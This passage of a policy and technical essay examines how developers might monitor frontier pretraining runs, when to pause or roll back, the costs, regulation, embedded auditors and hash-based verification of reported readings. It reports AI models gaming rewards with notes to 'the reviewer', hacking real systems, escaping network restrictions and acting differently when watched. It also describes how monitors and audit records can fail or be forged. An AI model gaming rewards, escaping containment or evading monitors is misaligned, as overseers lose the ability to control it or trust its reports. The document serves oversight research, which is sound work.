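*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives an unusually full record of both. It describes six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the largest with 375 billion parameters. The team treated restarts after hardware faults as routine and saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. A separate program checked the training loss every half hour. If the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and passed 1.2 at least once, the program restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the spike. A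 looser test sent a notification without restarting the run.

Usually the run could resume from the latest checkpoint. In 40 cases it had to go back further, by up to 4,217 steps. In one case the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555, and the software resumed from step 199,500. The spike came back at almost the same place in five of the six attempts that got that far. A rollback to step 196,000 cleared it, but new spikes followed, and at one point the software resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times. The team had deliberately set no limit on such repeats, because they treated repeated failures from one checkpoint as a sign that an engineer should step in and choose how far to go back.

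Earlier teams improvised more. *COPUS* (2026) describes two cases from 2022. Google's PaLM had roughly 20 spikes, and each time its engineers went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch that had triggered the spike. Meta's OPT team lowered the learning rate before restarting. Newer practice is to leave narrow spikes alone. The team that trained K2-V2, the predecessor of K2-Horizon, let training continue through one narrow spike but rolled back after a cluster of wide ones (*K2-V2*, 2025).

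Skipping a batch makes sense only if its text caused the spike. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers replayed the same batches from other checkpoints and saw no spike, so the state of the model must matter too. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) did trace two early spikes to the text, which included passages that repeated a single token throughout. Duplicated samples also made the loss dip 16 times in each phase of training, but removing them would have been difficult, so the team continued training with them.

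These alarms all concern efficiency, and the people who receive them control the run. They can quickly tell whether a response worked by checking whether the loss returns to its previous trajectory.

### Who can stop a run

The people who received a structural alarm would be less able to act on it. The training team would see the loss falling and find nothing to repair. The safety team would have more reason to care, but it does not control the run and could not yet say what the alarm meant.

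Senior leaders hold the formal authority to act. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2024 and 2025 versions, left the final judgement on a model's risk level to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. The companies' commitments depend on a model's capabilities. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework committed it to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical threshold. METR's comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting deployment as a shared element of these policies, but cancelling a release is a smaller step than stopping a training run.

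Emergencies need a faster route, and in August 2026 OpenAI described one for its monitoring of model behaviour. An alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

An incident on 20 September tested this kind of response. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the alert came within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Developers need to rehearse shutting down a run as well as responding to the alarm.

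The 30-minute rule would work poorly for structural alarms. Repeating an LLC estimate on a separate cluster can take hours, and no reading could conclusively show that nothing dangerous had happened, so nearly every alarm would end in a pause. Putting the burden of proof on those who want to continue is reasonable when a model may be breaking into a system, but much less so when the evidence is a bend in a curve.

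### Recorded pauses

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used their authority in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a rollback in February and a pause in the summer. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) covers the delay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November. The OpenAI rows come from the company's August announcement and TechSpot's report.

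| When | Company | What it did | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Rolled back three days of reinforcement learning | The model was gaming its rewards |
| By August | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release | A hacking incident and early evidence about Astra |
| By August | Anthropic | Paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks | Models had broken into real systems |
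| September | OpenAI | Suspended training of its most capable models | A model got around its network restrictions |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment first |

Only the November delay clearly concerned pretraining, and that run had not started. None of these cases is a clear precedent for stopping a pretraining run partway on safety grounds, let alone because of a structural statistic.

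February's rollback is the closest example of what a structural alarm might lead to. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this and changed the training environments so that it wouldn't learn it again. The team could see the behaviour it wanted to remove, which a bend in the LLC would not show.

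### A graded response

A sensible procedure would start with steps that use almost no resources and require more evidence before more disruptive ones. One possible version follows.

| Response | Evidence it should require | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Log the reading | The statistic crosses the alarm rule | Software |
| Keep the checkpoints around it | The same | Software |
| Repeat the measurement | No planned change in data, batch size or learning rate explains the reading | Monitoring team |
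| Run targeted capability tests | The change survives a repeat and lasts for several readings | Safety team |
| Restrict access to the weights | A test suggests a dangerous ability, even if the result is uncertain | Safety and security teams |
| Slow or pause training | Better tests confirm the ability, and current safeguards are too weak for it | Leadership, or on-call staff in an emergency |
| Roll back | The team knows which data or settings to change | Leadership and the training team |
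| Notify outsiders | A confirmed result changes an earlier safety judgement, or the law requires notice | Leadership |

A team has to start saving extra checkpoints before the alarm goes off. The K2-Horizon team deleted most of its old checkpoints and usually kept one every 5,000 steps. If a rule with a reading every 1,000 steps took 14 readings to detect a change, most checkpoints from around the change would be gone by the time of the alarm. Software could keep every checkpoint while the cumulative sum is well above zero and delete the extra ones if it falls back.

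Restricting access is worth doing on weaker evidence than pausing training, because it lets training continue. OpenAI relied only on the preliminary evidence when it applied its strictest security requirements to work involving Astra.

Rolling back comes late in the table because it would often achieve nothing on its own. Going back far enough may remove a loss spike. But induction heads form in every ordinary language model at fairly predictable times, so they would probably form again if the team rolled back and trained on the same data. The same may be true of other mechanisms. Rolling back is useful when the team also changes what caused the problem, as Anthropic did in February.

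The capability tests in the middle of the procedure are its weakest part. Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as its models showed in the summer's incidents. A clean result after an alarm is a reason to continue, but because the tests can miss problems, the team should keep the alarm on record and test again later.

### What a pause costs

Suppose a run uses 100,000 accelerators at an assumed price of $2.50 per hour. Leaving them idle for a day costs

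100,000 × 24 × $2.50 = $6 million

A two-week pause costs $84 million and a six-week pause $252 million. At the same price, the run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier would cost about $175 million, so a six-week pause would cost more than the training. A one-day pause would cost over three times as much as all the routine structural monitoring for that run.

These figures are too high if the accelerators can do other work, such as safety experiments or serving customers, and too low if the delay loses customers or a lead over competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

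The earlier example with invented error rates had about 58 alarms in a run, of which 14% marked a real gain in capability. Pausing for a day at every alarm would cost about $345 million in total, while running the short fine-tuning test after every alarm would cost about $40,000. A one-day pause on an untested alarm would be worth the money only if pausing at a real gain prevented more than $43 million of harm on average. Once a positive test had raised the probability of a real gain to 88%, that threshold would fall to about $7 million. Some harms are far larger than that, but it isn't obvious that one more day of pretraining would cause them.

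Delaying the next stage is usually better than pausing pretraining. Suppose an alarm comes ten days before the end of pretraining and the tests take three days. Pausing during the tests would cost $18 million. If the run continues, the company gets the results a week before it ends and, if they are bad, can still hold back reinforcement learning or internal use. OpenAI similarly held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards in smaller runs.

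The argument works because a model in pretraining, unlike one in much of reinforcement learning, does not run code or use tools. Theft is again the exception, since each further day of training may make the weights more valuable. In that case a pause is easier to justify, at least until the security team has protected the weights.

A delay between stages is also harder for outsiders to interpret, because it would look much the same as a natural gap between runs. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic's six weeks might be such a gap, with the chips being used for post-training in the meantime.

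### Incentives around the alarm

Repeated false alarms tire reviewers and tempt them to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some training environments that its automated monitors had flagged, which left flawed environments in use too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. The temptation would be even stronger with structural alarms, since a reviewer who dismissed every alarm in the example would be right 86% of the time. A developer could require a written reason for each dismissal and have a second team recheck a random sample. But rechecking helps only if someone can determine whether a dismissal was correct, and nobody can yet do that for most structural alarms.

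There would also be pressure to raise the thresholds, especially after a costly false alarm. Setting them before the run would help resist that pressure, but they sometimes need to change for good reasons. In the K2-Horizon run, the average loss was 0.88 at the end of the first phase and 1.10 just after the team changed the data and restarted the optimizer. The loss monitor's notification test, with limits of 0.95 and 0.99, would have gone off almost constantly at that point. The safety team could have to approve each change, and the old rule could run beside the new one for a while to show everyone which alarms the change removes. How well this works would depend on how independent the safety team is.

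Competition makes it harder to act on an alarm. Each company might prefer a general slowdown but loses ground if it slows down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A pause can also look like an admission of failure. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Thirteen days later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training too. Anthropic was the second of the leading AI labs to reveal such a pause, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Rules agreed in advance would make a pause less embarrassing, and legal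 waiting periods would impose the same delay on competitors. But both need a trigger that people trust more than they could trust a structural statistic today.

Another danger is that training optimises against the statistic. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in reinforcement learning so that the model would not be rewarded for evading it. In pretraining, the simplest precaution is to keep structural statistics out of the loss function and out of the choice of settings. Rollbacks can still introduce selection. In the first phase of K2-Horizon's largest run, 69% of the spike episodes happened on branches that the team later discarded. Discarding branches is fine for loss spikes, because the aim is to get rid of them. But if a team kept rolling back until a structural alarm no longer went off, it would be selecting a final model for not triggering the alarm, regardless of what was happening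 inside the model. The record should include every discarded branch and the alarms on it.

A reading that helps a safety team notice a new mechanism could also help a training team produce it sooner. Kalra and colleagues have already used a curvature measurement to choose a data mix, and Wang, Donoway and Murfet used sampled weights to decide which training examples to emphasise. Such uses give developers a commercial reason to build and maintain the tools, and this may be the most likely way for monitoring to become routine. But the same work could speed up the progress it was meant to restrain. A company could restrict the readings to its safety team, but that team needs the training engineers' help to distinguish a real change from the effects of a new batch size or a faulty chip. Since sharing the readings is probably unavoidable, it is more useful to restrict who may change the alarm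 rule or close an alarm.

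## Reporting training-run dynamics to regulators and auditors

The main laws on frontier AI require developers to disclose some facts about training, but developers report most of these to a regulator only when the model is finished or when the regulator asks. None of the laws requires a developer to disclose its loss curve, and none mentions curvature or the local learning coefficient (LLC).

### What the law requires

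| Rule | What it covers | Who receives it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training methods, main design choices, data, compute, training time, energy use | The EU's AI Office, on request |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | How the developer built the model; evaluations and their results | The AI Office, by the time of release |
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | The public, at release; the state, every three months for internal use |
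| New York, RAISE Act | Similar disclosures; safety incidents | The public; the state, within 72 hours of an incident |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety framework; yearly independent audit | The public; an outside auditor |
| US voluntary framework | Access to the model | Federal agencies, for up to 30 days before release |

The EU AI Act covers training in the most detail. Its list of required documentation includes "other relevant details related to the training", which the AI Office could interpret to include a loss curve. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, including for misleading answers to a request for this documentation. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will, so this duty can begin during a run. The notice is about compute,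 and the developer can send it without measuring anything inside the model.

The clearest place for structural monitoring is the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Signatories commit to running light evaluations at trigger points they choose in advance, such as an amount of training compute or a stage of development. A company could add a structural alarm to these triggers and describe the rule in the safety framework it gives the AI Office, but it is not required to. The Code also calls for qualified outside evaluators, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

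California lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach and its influence on New York and Illinois. Under SB 53, large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, but a change in the trend of an internal statistic would not count as one.

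The California law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, so the reports the law requires on individual models would not seem to cover them.

These state laws could still affect structural monitoring indirectly, because they hold companies to their own published frameworks. If a developer promised in its framework to take LLC readings throughout pretraining, an Illinois auditor could ask to see them. This gives the promise some force, but a cautious legal department might therefore leave it out of the framework.

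An executive order of 2 June 2026, summarised in Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to allow for up to 30 days of government access in their release plans. Officials finished the framework by 1 August, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that it would probably mirror evaluations already under way. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the government then presented the framework to leading companies but kept the text private. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it covers training records, though tests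 on a nearly finished model would not need them.

### Commitments and proposals

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence mentions monitoring during training. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee should receive the reports. The Accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating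 ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes part of the terms as companies policing themselves.

Structural statistics would fit into the first layer, but for the second, the internal team would have to show that the monitor detects what it should, which nobody can yet do for a large model. A company could meet the first layer's requirements more easily with capability tests alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would go much further. It would require risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits on recursive self-improvement and pace frontier development as a whole. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that companies would have to assess each frontier model when its training or internal use begins. A government agency could block a training run as well as a release through a defined administrative process, which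 Parekh calls close to a licence to train.

A risk assessment at the start of training could not include readings from the run, so the developer would have to rely on forecasts from smaller models, which predict final loss much better than abilities. To stop a run partway, the agency would need evidence from the run itself. Amodei favours thresholds based on capabilities over limits on compute, and under such thresholds the evidence would mostly be test results. A structural alarm might help the agency decide when to ask for a test, but it would be a poor legal basis for stopping a run, since the developer could offer many harmless explanations.

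The proposed speed limit is more promising for structural monitoring because it would allow time for slow measurements. Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help improve the next one, according to Parekh. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait for each model that "advances the frontier", as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

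In the earlier example of a run of 10²⁶ operations, LLC readings at 1,000 saved checkpoints would take about 440,000 GPU-hours. A developer that waited until the end of training could finish them in 60 days on about 300 GPUs, or in 14 days on about 1,300. At the slower speed measured on Pythia, it would need five times as many GPUs, but even that is a small part of a frontier cluster, so 14 days would be enough to measure all 1,000 checkpoints. The readings could still affect what the company allowed the model to do next, though they would come too late to affect pretraining.

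OpenAI published its own essay the same day, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh points out that the essay did not specify a government role, waiting period or means of enforcement.

### Assessors inside the company

An outside laboratory could easily check structural readings if it had the checkpoints, but sending them out would create another opportunity for theft, and the training schedule is a trade secret. Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the policy research institute GovAI, recommend embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. The table applies their recommendations to pretraining.

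| Question | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | Consequence for structural readings |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Monitoring of internal AI agents, security controls on those agents, and model alignment | Only alignment clearly reaches pretraining, because it covers the model's whole lifecycle |
| Access | Systems, staff and documents, on a par with comparable employees | Evaluators could see checkpoints, measurement code and the schedule |
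| Duration | Continuous, with extra investigations after incidents or major changes | Evaluators would already be there when an alarm went off |
| Publication | A detailed public report at least every quarter | A run of a month or two could end before the report appeared |
| Escalation | A senior employee, then the board or another oversight body; later also government | Evaluators could raise an urgent alarm during the run |

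If the developer refuses a request for information, it should give the evaluators a specific reason. It may redact sensitive material from the public report, but the evaluators keep editorial control and state whether a redaction affects their conclusions. The developer then publishes its plan for responding to the recommendations.

In March 2026, one person from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. METR found that changing a single environment variable made the system misclassify agent traffic, which made much of that traffic less likely to be monitored. Someone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have had little chance of finding this. A structural monitor could have similar faults. For example, a setting could leave one group of chips out of a Hessian calculation, and the calculation could still produce a plausible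 number.

METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models hacked another company's systems. The evaluators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. An evaluator with this level of access could not reproduce the figures in a developer's structural report.

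Embedded assessments suit these data well if the evaluators can run their own measurements, since the weights can stay on site. Finding people able to do this may be harder. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise matching every development role, and that auditors need access to staff more than to documents. Checking an LLC curve would require someone who understands both the sampler and the training system, and very few people do.

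Working beside employees could also make evaluators reluctant to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators might help, but each new team would have to learn the training system. Edwards and Chiodo also distrust a company's right to redact, even though Amodei has promised not to remove findings just because they are unfavourable.

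Krywko describes work by Transluce, an independent AI laboratory, which found that models behave slightly differently depending on who they think is asking. Structural readings could avoid this problem because they involve no questioner. An outside evaluator and an employee should get the same result from the same weights and settings.

### What a usable report would contain

An evaluator needs enough information to repeat a measurement and to rule out ordinary causes of a change. A curve without its settings would not be enough for either. The following report would be short enough to produce routinely.

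| Field | What the developer records | What it could reveal to a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic and settings | Estimator, step size, nβ, γ, number of chains, number format, measurement text | Little, unless the text is private |
| Measurement points | Step, token count and a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint | Batch size and length of the run |
| Readings | Every value with its error, including failed attempts | Learning rate and rate of progress |
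| Planned changes | Changes to data, batch size or learning rate, recorded before they happen | Much of the training recipe |
| Alarms and responses | The rule, each alarm, repeat readings, tests and discarded branches | Faults and unannounced abilities |
| Signatures | Who took the readings, who closed each alarm and which executive accepted the report | Almost nothing |

The signatures make particular people responsible for the decisions. An engineer can vouch for a reading but should not also have to decide whether training continues. The executive's signature would make it harder for the company to claim later that nobody senior knew about an alarm.

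Some fields that seem harmless alone reveal more in combination. For example, a competitor that knows a run's total operations and token count can work out the number of active parameters, using the usual figure of six operations per parameter per token.

A sharpness curve can also reveal the learning rate. If the run stays near AdamW's stability limit, the competitor can solve the earlier formula for it. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, a sharpness of 127,000 implies a learning rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁴. Repeating the calculation along the curve would recover much of the schedule.

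Developers have three main ways to limit these leaks, and each makes a different part of the evaluator's job harder.

On-site viewing lets evaluators see everything while protecting the company's secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite several precedents. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in lockable rooms with read-only access to a bank's systems. In patent cases, experts may read source code only on secured computers, they may not remove copies, and every inspection is logged. Senior bank examiners must wait a year before they can take paid work from certain banks they have supervised. Similar rules could keep a training recipe inside the company, but the public would have to trust the evaluators' account of it.

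Developers can share normalised curves for outsiders to inspect. The developer divides each reading by an early value and plots the result against the share of training completed, which hides the original values and the number of tokens. This removes little useful information about the LLC, because its absolute values are hard to compare between companies anyway. The curve keeps its shape, however, so a tenfold cut in the learning rate could still appear as a tenfold rise in sharpness. To hide this, the developer could also divide by the predicted stability limit, but outsiders would then have to trust that correction.

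With threshold-only notices, a regulator learns only that a statistic has crossed a limit. In the earlier example with invented error rates, it would receive about 58 notices during the run, and only 8 would mark a real gain in capability. If the developer sent a notice only after a positive follow-up test, the regulator would receive about 8, of which 7 would mark real gains. That number is manageable, but the notices would arrive later and the regulator would depend on the developer's test. A lack of notices could also mean that the monitor had broken. A signed message at fixed intervals, confirming that the monitor had run, would partly solve this.

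In a sensible arrangement, regulators would receive notices of confirmed alarms, the public would see normalised curves after the run, and embedded evaluators would examine the original records on site. Requiring full curves in public reports now would reveal a great deal about the training recipe, and few readers could interpret the statistics.

### Checking that the curves belong to the run

A developer could report false readings, omit an inconvenient one, or submit accurate readings from a different model. Evaluators can make all three harder with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can recover the file from the hash.

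The developer would hash every checkpoint when saving it and send the hash to the evaluator with the reading. Each record would also include the hash of the previous record, so the developer could not later insert, remove or change an entry without detection. Hashing a model split across many chips is simple, because each chip can hash its own slice. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for 1,000 checkpoints would take up only 32 kilobytes.

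The evaluator would later choose checkpoints at random, confirm that their hashes match and repeat the measurements. Loss is the easiest statistic to check, because it takes only a forward pass and has almost no random error. LLC estimates vary with the random draws, so the evaluator would have to compare any difference between the repeated and reported values with the usual scatter. A developer could therefore alter any one reading slightly without detection, but altering many in the same direction would be riskier. If every reported reading were too low by half its standard deviation, the average difference over 59 checks would be about 2.7 times its standard error.

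Random checks are much better at finding widespread fraud than at finding a single hidden alarm. The table gives the chance that 59 random checks from 1,000 readings would include at least one false reading, assuming that the evaluator can recognise it.

| False readings | Chance of checking at least one |
|---|---|
| 50 | 96% |
| 14 | 58% |
| 1 | 6% |

Repeating 59 LLC readings would take about 0.04% of the compute of a million-step run. Repeating all 1,000 would take about 0.6%, or nearly $900,000 for the run of 10²⁶ operations at $2 per GPU-hour. That is expensive for an audit, but auditors would not have to guess where the developer might have hidden something.

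Keeping the checkpoints could be more awkward. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, 1,000 copies of the 16-bit weights take 4 petabytes, and copies with the full optimizer state take 24 petabytes. The developer could avoid keeping them all if the evaluator randomly selected checkpoints during the run. The developer would send each checkpoint's hash and reading before learning whether to keep it, so it could not change the reading to prepare for a check. However, measurements on discarded checkpoints could not be repeated later.

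These checks show that a reading belongs to a checkpoint, but not that the checkpoint came from the claimed training run. To verify the origin, the evaluator has to start from one checkpoint, repeat the next training steps with the same data and settings, and compare the result with the following checkpoint. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a version of this, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. Repeating 100 steps takes 0.01% of the compute of a million-step run, so repeating 20 segments of that length would take 0.2%. However, the evaluator would also need the data, the optimizer state and a large part of the original cluster, which makes this practical only on site.

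The two results will rarely match exactly. Chips can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and the differences grow over many steps. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can also send a token to another expert. The evaluator therefore has to accept small discrepancies, and a forger can exploit that tolerance.

Rui Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker could fake a proof-of-learning record by making small changes to the training examples that make the gradients move the weights towards a model the attacker already has. In 2023, Congyu Fang and colleagues found attacks that needed less computation and worked across different verification settings. They concluded that nobody could prove such a method secure without a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning. Sending hashes during the run would make these attacks harder,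 because the forger would need the finished model before the run was supposed to have produced it. A developer could still train the real model earlier and then stage a false run.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added a check based on memorisation. A model usually predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has not yet seen, so an evaluator can test whether a checkpoint has recently trained on the claimed data, using only forward passes. The check caught the proof-of-learning attacks known at the time, but it can miss small amounts of added data, so a developer could still hide a few examples designed to teach the model a particular behaviour.

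Zero-knowledge proofs would in principle solve the secrecy problem, because they let a developer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. In a 2024 paper on such proofs for training, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters, on a batch of 16 images. Checking the proof took 130 milliseconds. A frontier model has tens of thousands of times as many parameters and processes millions of tokens per step, so this method is far from practical for a complete run.

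Checking the submitted records cannot rule out a second run that the developer never reported. Evaluators could compare the reported training with the cluster's usage logs, but the logs would have to be detailed and nearly complete to reveal such a run. A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million at $2 per GPU-hour, which is only 1.4% of Anthropic's recent quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure.

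It is easier to start from the model the company uses. Fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their pretrained values, while two models trained from different random starting points have largely unrelated weights. An evaluator on site could therefore compare the released model with the last pretraining checkpoint in the records. If the company had trained the released model on the outputs of a larger one, a practice called distillation, a match would confirm only the smaller model's history, so the evaluator would also need to ask for the larger model's records.
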